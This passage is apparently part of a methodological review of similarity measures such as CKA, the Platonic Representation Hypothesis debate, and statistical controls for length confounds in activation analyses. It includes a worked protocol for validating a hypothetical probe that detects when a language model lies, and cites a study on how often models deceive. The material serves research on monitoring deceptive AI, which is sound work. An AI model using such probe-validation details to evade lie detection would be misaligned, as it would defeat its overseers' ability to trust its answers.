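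Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on ten image networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer of another should be the one in the same position. CKA matched layers correctly 99.3% of the time. Five scores based on canonical correlation, which ignores the relative size of directions, were correct between 1.4% and 15.1% of the time. The other scores also did reasonably well on transformers.

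CKA can't directly replace the cosine between two texts, because their tokens don't correspond one to one. Researchers can either pair up some of the tokens, as Mitra and Kumar did, or use one row per text and compare two models. Token count can still affect the second comparison if both models encode it.

### When a few directions decide the score

In CKA, the variances of the directions enter as squares, so strong directions count for more than their share of the variance. Suppose two models each encode text length along one direction with variance 100, and each has 100 other directions with variance 1 that are unrelated to the other model's. Length then accounts for half of the variance in each model, but CKA is 100² / (100² + 100 × 1²) = 0.99, close to the value of 1 for identical models. Without the length direction it would be 0. When PC1 holds most of the variance, as in the middle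 layers of many language models, CKA depends almost entirely on how similar PC1 is in the two models.

A strong direction can also make similar models look different. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023) found in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that they could often change CKA without substantially changing a model's behavior. One way is to shift the activations for a subset of the inputs. For example, if activations have 100 independent directions of variance 1, and a random tenth of the inputs are shifted by 30 along one of those directions, CKA between the original and shifted activations is only 0.12, although 99 of the 100 coordinates are the same. If the next layer doesn't use the shifted direction, the model's output is the same too.

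Strong enough noise has a similar effect. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding irrelevant noise to one of two identical representations can lower the CKA between them.

Similarity scores also depend on how researchers select and preprocess the activations. Kornblith and colleagues note that linear CKA is the same quantity as the RV coefficient, an older statistic. But Mitra and Kumar found that the RV coefficient rose with the length ratio in CodeLlama-7B while CKA fell. The two can disagree only if the calculations used different tokens or different preprocessing, so the reversal from cosine to CKA may partly reflect those choices.

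### The bias from too few rows

CKA is high even for unrelated data when there are few rows and many dimensions. Suppose each of 100 texts has a vector of 4,096 independent random numbers with variance 1. The dot product of a text's vector with itself is about 4,096, but with any other text's vector it is typically only about 64 in size, with a random sign. A second, unrelated set of random vectors gives the same pattern, so both tables of dot products have large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. The matching diagonals raise CKA even though the two sets are unrelated.

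Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an approximation for this bias. For N rows and P dimensions in both tables, it simplifies to P / (P + N + 1). With P = 4,096, unrelated data have these scores:

| Rows | Expected CKA |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 |
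| 100,000 | 0.04 |

The first row is relevant to Mitra and Kumar's average CKA of 0.9997 between translated sentences, which they took as evidence of convergence. They accepted sentence pairs with as few as three matching tokens, and pairs with so few tokens would score almost 1 whatever the model had learned.

Real activations have a smaller bias because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of CKA when a researcher shuffles the rows of one table:

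chance level = √(D_X × D_Y) / (N − 1)

D is the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions a table effectively uses. Two layers of the same width can have different values of D, and therefore different chance levels. If both tables use about 50 directions, the chance level is 0.51 with 100 rows and 0.05 with 1,000.

Debiased CKA leaves out the diagonal of the similarity tables and adjusts the centring to match. Its average over shuffled rows is 0, and with N rows its typical deviation from 0 is √(2/(N(N − 3))), or about 0.014 when N = 100, so it can be slightly negative. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) points out that no estimator of CKA is completely unbiased, because the denominator must also be estimated from the data.

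Murphy and colleagues tested the correction by comparing two image networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. Ordinary CKA was high even when random numbers replaced the brain data. For real fMRI data, it was only slightly higher than when they shuffled the pictures, and for MEG, which measures magnetic fields outside the head, shuffling made no difference. Debiased CKA was about zero for random and shuffled data and positive for the real fMRI data. It also showed the known pattern in which early visual areas resemble early network layers. It still showed no match for MEG, though Murphy and colleagues think better preprocessing or more data might reveal one.

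Using more rows also helps. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), most versions of CKA for image models stabilized at about 10,000 images. Neither more rows nor debiasing changes the weight CKA gives to strong directions, so a length direction shared by both models would still raise the score.

### Do different models converge on one representation?

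In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks trained on different kinds of data converge on a shared model of reality as they become more capable. Part of their evidence was that more capable language models arranged captions more like the way image models arranged the matching pictures.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argued that model size inflates such scores in two ways. Larger models have wider activations, which raises the chance level of CKA. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the highest score over all pairs of layers, which rises by chance as the number of pairs grows.

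Their remedy works with any similarity score. They shuffle which caption belongs to which picture, using the same shuffle for all layers, and find the highest score over all layer pairs again. After repeating this many times, they take a high percentile of the results, usually the 95th, as the threshold τ. For a score with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or 0 if the observed score is below τ. Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, and a large one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40. Their calibrated scores are 0.20 and 0.17, so the large model's apparent advantage disappears.

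Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of a language model and an image model, using 1,024 captioned pictures. They then correlated each score with the capability of the language model:

| Score | Correlation before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (the mismatch left after rotating one table onto the other) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
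| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKNNA (a version of CKA restricted to neighbours) | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

Mutual nearest neighbours is the average share of an input's ten nearest neighbours that the two models have in common. It kept its trend, as did a third neighbour-based score. A score based on canonical correlation lost its trend, as CKA did. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are close together, but not on the distances between them. They present this as a refinement of the original hypothesis.

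Calibration hardly changes neighbour overlap because the overlap expected by chance doesn't depend on the models. With 1,024 inputs and ten neighbours, it is always 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

### Replies to the re-examination

Other groups soon challenged the conclusion that only neighbourhoods converge. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore tested a global score that ignores exact distances. The score counts the links that two models share in their minimum spanning trees, the shortest networks of links that connect all inputs. After calibration, this score also rose with model size. The trend weakened for both this score and neighbour overlap when the lengths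 of the shared links also had to agree.

Shi and colleagues reply that the tree is less global than it looks, because it always links each input to its nearest neighbour. Such nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that image and language models shared.

They also question whether CKA lost its trend. The threshold depends on the layer pair with the highest chance level, which needn't be the pair with the highest real score. Suppose the highest-scoring pair scores 0.30 and its own threshold is 0.05, while another pair has a threshold of 0.25. Calibrating the maximum gives (0.30 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.07, but calibrating the highest-scoring pair alone gives 0.26. If larger models have layers with higher chance levels, calibrating the maximum can turn a rising trend into a falling one.

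Shi and colleagues measured this in four families of language models, using the rank correlation between CKA and model size:

| Model family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In Pythia, CKA rose much faster with model size than the threshold did, so the trend remained. With debiased CKA, whose chance level is zero at every layer, calibration changed the trends by at most 0.06. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the model, calibration did not change the direction of the CKA trend in any of the four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

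Their explanation is incomplete, however. Calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum should have preserved the LLaMA-1 trend, but that trend also came out negative, at −0.88. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA trends are also weak evidence, because each is based on only three model sizes.

Clipping extreme values had an even larger effect. Huh and colleagues clipped them before scaling every vector to norm 1. With this method, the middle-layer trends in BLOOMZ were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. When Shi and colleagues scaled the vectors without clipping, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92. Massive activations are a plausible cause, since clipping limits them. The neighbour-based evidence for convergence therefore also depends on how researchers treat extreme values.

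Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) shows examples in which a larger collection gives an image model and a language model better matches, but the two models' matches are no longer the same. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the median overlap for ten neighbours fell from 0.091 with 256 pictures to 0.0085 with 16,384. But the chance level fell faster, so the overlap rose from about twice chance to about 14 times chance. The test is harder with the larger collection because the ten nearest of 16,384 pictures are much more alike than the ten nearest of 256.

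Text length can affect neighbour overlap too. Under the averaging formula, unrelated texts have a higher cosine when they are longer, so the longest texts tend to be the nearest neighbours of all the others. Two language models that average over tokens could therefore share neighbours without representing any of the same content. In a comparison with an image model, the length effect would more likely hide agreement, since the image model doesn't receive the captions.

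Calibration by shuffling wouldn't correct for this. Shuffling destroys every correspondence between the two tables, including any caused by length, so agreement caused by length counts as real. Shuffling only among texts with similar token counts would keep most of that agreement in the baseline. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles of this kind when the inputs fall into groups.

### What each measure ignores

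| Measure | Not affected by | Still affected by |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | The norms of the two vectors | The shared vector, and token count under mean pooling |
| Cosine after subtracting the mean | A vector shared by all texts | Noise left after averaging |
| Cosine corrected with random halves | Independent noise in the tokens | Anything constant throughout a text, such as its layout |
| Cosine after whitening | The relative size of directions | Noise in weak directions, and too few texts |
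| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform scaling and a shared vector | Strong directions, and the number of rows |
| Debiased CKA | The same as CKA, and on average the number of rows when data are unrelated | Strong directions |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Changes that keep each input's ranking of the others by distance | The number of inputs, and token count under mean pooling |
| Any score calibrated by shuffling | The average level of chance agreement | Nuisance variables that both tables encode |

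## Which statistical controls work, and how do they fail?

Replacing cosine with another measure leaves in place any length effect in the activations themselves, so researchers also control for length when they analyse the scores. They can subtract its estimated effect, compare only texts of similar length, or measure how much a score improves prediction over token count alone. When their assumptions fail, these methods can leave a false effect in place, remove a real one or create a new false one.

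### Partial correlation

Partial correlation measures whether two quantities still vary together after a researcher has removed the linear effect of a third from both. Suppose x is a score, y is the concept (1 for lies and 0 for honest answers) and z is token count. If r is the correlation between each pair,

partial r = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

For example, if the score and lying have a correlation of 0.6, and each has a correlation of 0.7 with token count, length alone would produce a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 between score and lying. Subtracting 0.49 from 0.6 leaves 0.11, and dividing by 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 gives a partial correlation of 0.22.

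The formula assumes that length has a linear effect on both quantities. A rank-based version relaxes this assumption by first replacing every value with its rank. Token counts of 10, 20 and 5,000 become 1, 2 and 3, so one very long text can't dominate the result.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, used both versions. They tried to predict how strongly a model's behaviour shifts when researchers add a direction to its activations. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared distance between the average activations for desired and undesired answers divided by the variance within the two groups. They controlled for dataset and layer, but not for length.

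In Qwen3-14B, controlling for dataset lowered the ordinary correlation between this ratio and steerability only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.73, but it lowered the rank correlation from 0.68 to 0.43. A few combinations of dataset and layer with extreme values may be keeping the ordinary correlation high, so it's worth reporting both.

Controlling for a category such as dataset leaves only the differences within each group, so the choice of category can change the sign of a result. Bhattarai and Alhanai measured how steerability correlates with intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many directions the activations vary along. In Qwen3-14B, the rank correlation was −0.08 without controls, −0.24 when they controlled for layer and +0.25 when they controlled for dataset.

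### Residualising

To residualise a score, a researcher fits a line that predicts the score from token count, then subtracts the prediction from each text's actual score. This gives a corrected score for every text, which the researcher can plot or pass to a classifier, whereas partial correlation gives one number for the whole dataset.

In the quiz example, wrong answers averaged 60 tokens with a mean cosine of 0.93, and right answers averaged 20 tokens with a mean cosine of 0.88. The line through these two points is cosine = 0.855 + 0.00125 × tokens. A 60-token answer with a cosine of 0.95 has a residual of 0.02, and a 20-token answer with a cosine of 0.87 has a residual of −0.01.

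This line passes through both class averages, so it removes the whole gap between right and wrong answers, even if length had nothing to do with it. The slope within each class gives a better estimate. If the cosine rises by 0.0005 per token within each class, the 40 extra tokens account for 0.02 of the 0.05 gap and leave 0.03. Regressing the score on both token count and class gives an estimate of this shared slope.

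For a probe, the researcher residualises each coordinate of the activations on length. This prevents a linear probe from using the part of a coordinate that varies linearly with length, but it would leave much of a curved representation in place, such as the one Gurnee and colleagues found for character counts.

### Binning and the law of total covariance

In binning, the researcher sorts texts into groups of similar length, measures the association within each group and averages the results. This doesn't assume that the measurements change linearly with length.

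Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, shows how much this can matter. Earlier work had found that a model told to love owls can write lists of numbers that make a second model, trained on them, prefer owls too. One proposed explanation is that certain numbers and animals are linked in the model's vocabulary. To test this, Velmurugan measured how likely a model was to name a number after a prompt about loving an animal, and to name the animal after a prompt about loving the number. If the animal and number are linked, these scores should rise together.

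The test used 18 animals and all 1,110 strings of one to three digits. The two Qwen3 models use one token per digit, so the strings differ in token count. Adding up log-probabilities penalises longer strings, and a common remedy is to divide by the number of tokens. These are the average correlations:

| How the number was scored | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over tokens, all strings together | −0.098 | −0.162 |
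| Average per token, all strings together | +0.097 | +0.233 |
| Average per token, within strings of equal width | −0.049 | −0.032 |

The positive association exists only when strings of different widths are pooled. The law of total covariance explains why. For two scores X and Y and a group variable w (here the number of digits),

Cov(X, Y) = E[Cov(X, Y | w)] + Cov(E[X | w], E[Y | w])

When strings are grouped by length, the covariance between two scores across all strings is the average covariance within groups plus the covariance between the group averages. Suppose two short strings have the scores (1, 2) and (2, 1), and two long ones have (5, 6) and (6, 5). The covariance within each group is −0.25. The group averages are (1.5, 1.5) and (5.5, 5.5), and their covariance is 4. The total is 3.75, which corresponds to a correlation of +0.88, although the correlation within each group is −1.

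Dividing by token count changed the average score at each width, which changed the second term. Only 110 of the 1,110 strings have fewer than three digits, but they were enough to reverse the sign. Velmurugan's scores are log-probabilities, but the same law applies to cosines and probe scores.

### Exact matching

The strictest form of binning compares only texts with exactly the same token count. Li, Wu and Cui (2026) used it alongside partial correlation in *Verifiable but Not Predictable*. They trained linear probes on an encoder's single vector for each Wikipedia sentence to predict how many propositions, or minimal units of meaning, people had found in it. Longer sentences contain more propositions, so the probes could have relied on length.

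| Predictor | Rank correlation with the human count | After controlling for token count | Equal-length pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token count | 0.810 | −0.042 | Undefined |
| CPIDR, a rule-based proposition counter | 0.659 | −0.179 | 41.6% |
| Probe on MiniLM (2021) | 0.827 | 0.490 | 69.8% |
| Probe on Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B (2025) | 0.768 | 0.399 | 66.9% |

Without controls, token count beat the Qwen probe, and CPIDR looked useful. When the sentences in a pair had equal length, CPIDR did worse than guessing, while both probes still ordered about two thirds of the pairs correctly. The probes therefore contain information about propositions that can't come from length alone.

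The 2,341 pairs come from only 539 sentences, so the average sentence appears in almost nine pairs. Li and colleagues resampled pairs as if they were independent, which made their confidence intervals too narrow. Token-level tests exaggerate significance for the same reason.

Matching requires the classes to overlap in length. If lies run from 40 to 90 tokens and honest answers from 5 to 30, there are no pairs to compare. A regression would still produce an estimate, but only by extending each class's line to lengths at which it has no examples. If the classes overlap only partially, matching discards the examples that have no counterpart, and the result applies to a narrower range than the original data. *Confounds in neuroimaging* gives the example of matching men and women on strength, which would discard a large portion of the strongest and weakest people.

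Researchers can also match texts by editing them, as Nyoma did by padding honest prompts with filler, but padding adds content as well as length.

Matching can also raise accuracy. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, predicted whether a brain scan came from a man or a woman, treating brain size as a confound. They discarded 40–46% of the 217 people to balance brain size, yet the classifier often became more accurate. In a simulated dataset chosen to show the effect clearly, accuracy rose from 59% to 80%. Before matching, the classifier had misclassified about 75% of the cases that were later discarded, but only 20% of those kept. Snoek and colleagues conclude that matching inflates accuracy by removing difficult cases.

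That conclusion may be too broad, because some of the increase could be real. Suppose a score correlates at 0.3 with lying and not at all with length, while lying correlates at 0.65 with length. The partial correlation between the score and lying, controlling for length, is then 0.39, so the score separates lies from honest answers better when they are equally long. Accuracy on matched texts still does not reliably predict accuracy on the original mix.

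### Length-only and shuffled baselines

A researcher can test whether a score improves on token count by fitting one classifier on length alone and another on length plus the score, then comparing them on held-out texts. Suppose the score has a correlation of 0.6 with lying, length has a correlation of 0.7 with lying, and the score and length have a correlation of 0.7 with each other. Length then explains 49% of the variance in lying, and adding the score raises this to 51%. The researcher can also run the test in reverse, predicting the score from length and then adding the concept as a predictor.

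If length is added to a classifier as a predictor, the classifier's accuracy includes whatever length contributes, as Snoek and colleagues point out. Reporting that accuracy therefore does not control for length. Only the improvement over a classifier that uses length alone is informative.

Shuffling tests whether an analysis can produce a result when there is no real effect. Shuffling the labels "lie" and "honest" across all texts removes every link between label and text, including the link with length. Shuffling only among texts of equal length preserves the link with length, so the shuffled results show what length alone can produce. Random vectors with the original token counts test only for the effect of averaging.

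A shuffled baseline can also expose an error in the analysis. In another experiment, Velmurugan copied an activation from one number prompt (the donor) into a run on another (the recipient) and measured how far the model's animal scores followed the donor. The first analysis found an effect even with shuffled donors, because the recipient's score was part of both quantities being compared. If A, B and C are independent and have equal variance, A − C and B − C still have a correlation of 0.5. Velmurugan switched to a regression that included the recipient's score as a separate term, and the shuffled donors then had almost no effect.

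### What an imperfect control leaves behind

Controlling for a badly measured nuisance variable removes only part of its effect. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, both of which rise on hot days. Over 120 days, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02. Controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33, because the ratings were a noisy measure of temperature.

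Reliability is the share of a measurement's variance that comes from the real quantity instead of noise. It was 0.4 for the heat ratings, but even with a more reliable measurement, controlling for a confound removes only part of its effect. Suppose length has a correlation of 0.7 with both a score and lying, which fully explains the correlation of 0.49 between them. If the researcher measures length with a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlations with length shrink to 0.7 × √0.8 = 0.63. The partial correlation between the score and lying is then (0.49 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39) = 0.16, when it should be 0.

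Researchers can count tokens exactly, but the score may depend on something that token count only approximates, such as the effective number of independent tokens. Character counts, or token counts from another model's tokenizer, add further noise.

A control with the wrong shape, or with bins that are too wide, has the same effect as measurement error. In every row of this table, length explains the whole correlation of 0.49, so a perfect control would leave 0:

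| How the researcher controls for length | Partial correlation left |
|---|---|
| A measurement with a reliability of 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Token count, when the effect follows its logarithm | 0.11 |
| Two bins | 0.19 |
| Four bins | 0.06 |
| Ten bins | 0.01 |

The second row assumes equal numbers of texts with 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 tokens. The last three rows assume a linear effect, lengths spread evenly over a range, and bins of equal width. Real lengths are usually spread less evenly. In Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's group of longest commands, for example, length still varied almost fivefold.

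Using ranks largely fixes the problem in the second row, because token count and its logarithm put texts in the same order. Ranks don't help when an effect changes direction as length increases. If a coordinate is high for 10-token and 50-token answers but low for 30-token ones, its correlation with length can be zero, and a linear control for length would then leave the coordinate unchanged. A lie-detection probe could still use that coordinate if most lies had about 30 tokens.

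More data makes these errors look more convincing. With 1,000 texts, a false partial correlation of 0.16 would almost always be statistically significant. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated false-positive rates for a test that should have a rate of 5%. With a reliability of 0.8, the rate was 9% for 120 observations with correlations of 0.5, and 25% for 30,000 observations with correlations of 0.2. They recommend models that include the reliability. In the example above, dividing 0.63 by √0.8 restores the true 0.7 and brings the partial correlation back to 0, but the researcher has to know the reliability.

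### Controlling for a consequence of the concept

Controlling for length can hide a real effect when length is a mediator, even if length is measured perfectly. Suppose lying raises the cosine only by making answers longer, and length has a correlation of 0.7 with both lying and the cosine. The partial correlation between lying and the cosine, controlling for length, is then 0, even though lying does raise the cosine.

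Controlling for length can also create an association. Suppose lies are longer, answers to difficult questions are longer, and the cosine reflects only difficulty. If lying is unrelated to difficulty, it's also unrelated to the cosine. But among answers of equal length, the honest ones will tend to be about harder questions, because something other than lying must have made them long. If length has a correlation of 0.5 with both lying and the cosine, and lying and the cosine are uncorrelated, their partial correlation after controlling for length is −0.33.

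### Leakage through the correction

Researchers cross-validate a probe by training it on part of the data, testing it on the rest, and repeating this with different splits. If they residualise the whole dataset before splitting it, the test texts influence the correction applied to the training texts.

In an extreme case, residualising on length can reduce a probe's held-out accuracy to 0%. If all lies have one length and all honest answers another, residualising makes the class averages equal. For example, two lies might have residuals of 1 and −1, and so might two honest answers. If the researcher holds out the lie at 1, the only lie left for training is at −1, while the honest answers average 0. A probe that picks the closer average then classifies the held-out lie as honest. It misclassifies each of the other three texts in the same way when that text is held out.

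Residualising the whole dataset can push classification performance below chance. Snoek and colleagues got 0% accuracy this way in a simulation with 1,000 random features and a nuisance variable that perfectly matched the classes. On real brain scans, the same method often pushed performance significantly below chance. When they instead fitted the correction on each training set and applied it to the matching test set, performance stayed above chance but was lower than without any control.

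Fitting the correction on the training data is necessary but not sufficient. In *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022) predicted the age of 9,302 people from brain scans. The average error was 4.8 years without controlling for head movement. When they removed the effect of movement with a correction fitted on the training data, the error rose to 8.2 years, worse than the 7.1 years for shuffled ages. They attribute this to the correction removing information that age and movement share.

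Chyzhyk and colleagues propose leaving the data unchanged and choosing test sets in which the nuisance variable is unrelated to the target. On these test sets the error was 5.1 years, so movement couldn't account for most of the prediction. For a deception probe, this would mean testing on lies and honest answers with the same distribution of lengths. This is a fair test of what the probe learned, but a probe that relied on length in training may fail even if the activations also contain a usable sign of deception.

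Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) found in *Confound-leakage* that residualising can also add information about the nuisance variable to the data, even when the data are split correctly. Suppose a feature is always 0 or 1 and averages 0.50 for short texts and 0.52 for long ones. Subtracting each group's average turns 0 and 1 into −0.50 and 0.50 for short texts, and into −0.52 and 0.48 for long ones. Both averages are now 0, but each corrected value shows whether the text is short or long.

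A decision tree, which splits data at cut-off values, can use such tiny differences. In a speech-based classifier for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, removing the effects of age, sex, education and depression scores raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86. To test for leakage, Hamdan and colleagues shuffled every feature to break its relation to the diagnosis, then removed the effect of depression. The AUROC was still 0.84, so most of the apparent signal must have come from the correction. They warn that passing this test doesn't rule out leakage.

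Such leakage did not appear in tests with linear models, so linear probes should be safer than small neural networks or decision trees. The risk also grows with the number of features, and activations have thousands.

Other preprocessing steps can also leak information from the test data. In a pilot study with 48 sentences, Li and colleagues whitened the activations using all the sentences, including those held out for testing. They concluded that the 2021 encoder contained little information about propositions and that modern encoders needed whitening, but both results disappeared when they kept the training and test data separate.

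Simple centring can have a similar effect when there are more dimensions than texts. Subtracting the average of all activations, including the held-out one, makes them sum to zero, so the held-out activation equals minus the sum of the others. If the labels are centred in the same way and a linear probe without a constant fits the training labels exactly, its prediction for the held-out text is minus the sum of the training labels. This equals the correct label, even if the activations are random.

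### A worked protocol

Suppose a researcher has a model answer 800 factual questions, once honestly and once with an instruction to lie. The researcher averages the activations over each answer and builds a deception centroid from the lies on 200 of the questions. On the other 600, cosine similarity to this centroid predicts lying with an AUROC of 0.77. The figures below are also hypothetical but consistent with each other, and each step names a result that would invalidate the finding.

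1. Plot the token counts of the prompts and the answers for both classes. A difference is likely. *LH-Deception* (2025), for example, reports a correlation of 0.72 across models between the length of their interactions and how often they deceived. Here, lies average 60 tokens and honest answers 45, and token count alone has an AUROC of 0.74. If the two classes didn't overlap in length, no analysis could save the finding, and the researcher would need new data.

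2. Find out why the lies are longer. If the instruction to lie is longer than the instruction to be honest, rewrite them to the same length and run the model again. The finding is sunk if the AUROC then falls to 0.5. If the lies are still longer because the model elaborates when it lies, answer length is a mediator. The remaining steps then test whether the cosine adds anything to length, and a failure wouldn't show that lying leaves the activations unchanged.

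3. Replace the activations with random vectors that share a common offset, keep the token counts, and repeat the whole analysis. The random vectors have an AUROC of 0.74, because their cosine rises with token count. If the real activations had also scored 0.74, there would be no sign of anything beyond averaging.

4. Fit a classifier on token count, allowing for a curved effect, then add the cosine. Test both versions on questions that played no part in fitting them. The AUROC rises from 0.74 to 0.79. Without a clear improvement, the cosine would be useless as a lie detector.

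5. Compare lies with honest answers of exactly the same token count. The lie has the higher cosine in 69% of pairs. A figure near 50% would sink the finding, as long as there were enough pairs to detect a moderate effect. To estimate the uncertainty, resample whole questions, because pairs that share a question aren't independent.

6. Shuffle the labels among answers of equal length and repeat everything, including the construction of the centroid, 1,000 times. If more than 5% of the shuffled datasets reach an AUROC of 0.77, length is a sufficient explanation.

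7. Residualise the cosine with a line fitted on the training questions only. The AUROC is 0.66, slightly below the 69% for matched pairs, because a line fitted to both classes together attributes some of the difference between them to length. An AUROC above 0.77 would be a reason to look for leakage or a badly fitting line. If the effect appeared here but not in the matched pairs, the researcher should trust the pairs and drop the finding.

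8. Test the same centroid on lies in other formats, including true and false answers given under the same instruction. An AUROC near or below 0.5 would mean that the cosine had been tracking the instruction or the layout.

If the finding passes all eight steps, the researcher can claim that, in this model and these formats, lies have a higher cosine to the centroid than honest answers of the same length, and that using the cosine alongside token count as a predictor raises the AUROC by 0.05.

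## How often do findings shrink, reverse or survive, and which have been withdrawn?

No survey appears to have measured how often findings about activations disappear once researchers control for length, norm or position.

### Why there is no base rate

The nearest surveys count things other than how often findings shrink, reverse or survive. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) examined 186 claims from interpretability papers for causal wording that went beyond the evidence, with a language model as the main annotator. On average, such wording appeared in 35% of the claims in an applied paper and 64% of those in a paper that traces circuits, the parts of a model that carry out a particular task. The paper warns against citing these rates as a sign that the findings are untrustworthy, because researchers may be using causal words loosely.

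Two other 2026 papers with titles that begin with "Position" reviewed published research, but neither recorded whether findings survived a control. *Position*, on explainability research, used a language model to record what conference papers claim, and an average of 56% claimed to test whether their explanations match what the explained model does. *Position*, on causal claims, checked whether ten interpretability papers state their assumptions.

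Published cases can't replace a survey. Critics may be more likely to publish when they show that a famous result reduces to text length than when they find that it holds. Authors tend to report the controls their findings passed and may abandon projects that failed them. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) adds that negative results and replications often don't fit into a paper.

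Suppose a list contains ten failures and ten survivals. The true failure rate is 9% if failures are ten times as likely as survivals to be published, and 91% if the reverse is true.

Counts within one study are easier to interpret if the researchers report everything they tested. In Li and colleagues' study of propositions, all three probes passed the control for token count and both rule-based measures failed it. But five measures on one dataset are too few to support conclusions about the field.

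### The laws of semantic change

The best-documented reversal comes from research on how word meanings change. "Broadcast", for example, once described a way of scattering seeds. To measure such changes, researchers compute a vector for each word in each decade from the words that appear near it, then take the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between a word's vectors from different decades. These vectors are not language model activations, but their cosines are subject to the same kind of noise.

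*Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (2016), by William Hamilton and colleagues, proposed two laws. According to the law of conformity, frequent words change more slowly, and the rate follows a negative power of frequency. According to the law of innovation, words with more senses change faster than equally frequent words with fewer. A 2015 paper had already proposed a law of prototypicality, which holds that typical members of a category change less than unusual ones.

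In *Outta Control*, Dubossarsky, Weinshall and Grossman (2017) tested all three laws on text in which no meaning could have changed. They shuffled five-word sequences from twentieth-century English fiction so that each artificial "decade" contained equal shares of every real one. Any change the method still detected had to be noise. Dubossarsky reprinted the full study in *Semantic change at large* (2018).

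The correlation between a word's frequency and its measured change was −0.748 in the real text and −0.747 in the shuffled text. Regressions gave a similar picture:

| Predictors of change | Variance explained, real text | Variance explained, shuffled text |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 67% | 56% |
| Frequency and number of senses | 68% | 60% |
| Frequency and typicality | 65% | 60% |

(The last row comes from a regression with a different structure, so it can be lower than the first.)

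The formula for mean pooling shows how noise can produce this pattern. A word's vector summarises its occurrences in a decade, much as a mean-pooled vector summarises the tokens in a text. For a word whose meaning hasn't changed, two samples of n occurrences have an expected cosine distance of

1 − 1/(1 + ρ/n) = ρ/(n + ρ)

When n is much larger than ρ, this is about ρ/n, so a word ten times as frequent appears to change a tenth as much. Noise alone therefore produces a negative power law, the same form as the law of conformity.

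Dubossarsky and colleagues proved a related result for vectors of raw word counts. Their main analysis used vectors compressed to 300 dimensions, and they found that the compression distorted rare words more than frequent ones. Without compression, frequency explained only 8% of the variance in the real text and none in the shuffled text. They concluded that frequency probably affects semantic change, but much less than the 2016 paper had claimed, and that a word's number of senses explains almost nothing beyond what frequency explains. *Survey of Computational Approaches to Lexical Semantic Change* (2018) also reports that the effects largely disappear or become much smaller in the control conditions.

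Frequency may still have a real effect, even though the correlations in the real and shuffled text are nearly identical. If real changes in meaning were unrelated to frequency, they would add variation that frequency can't explain, and the correlation should be weaker in the real text than in the shuffled text. Since it wasn't, either the real changes were small compared with the noise, or they also depend on frequency.

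### A defence of the frequency law

Rettenmeier's master's thesis, *Word Embeddings* (2020), defended the law of conformity by reducing the noise in word vectors. Training involves random choices, so two runs on the same text give different vectors. Rettenmeier took two centuries of American English text, trained the vectors for each decade 32 times, rotated the results to line them up, and averaged them. The control was the same text mixed at random into 20 batches.

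| Method for computing word vectors | Real text, one run | Mixed text, one run | Real text, average of 32 | Mixed text, average of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 30% | 7% | 31% | 0% |
| GloVe | 61% | 45% | 62% | 25% |
| fastText | 20% | 11% | 35% | 8% |

With averaging, the gap between real and mixed text grew to between 27 and 37 percentage points. The gap is the difference in how much of the variance in measured change word frequency explained. This is good evidence that frequent words did change more slowly in this collection, although GloVe still produced a substantial false effect in the mixed text.

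Averaging doesn't account for the whole disagreement with Dubossarsky and colleagues. With word2vec, a single run already gave a gap of 23 points, compared with 11 in their study. Rettenmeier also used different texts, words and methods for computing the vectors, and any of these could have contributed. The thesis did not retest the laws about senses and typicality.

### Retractions and self-corrections

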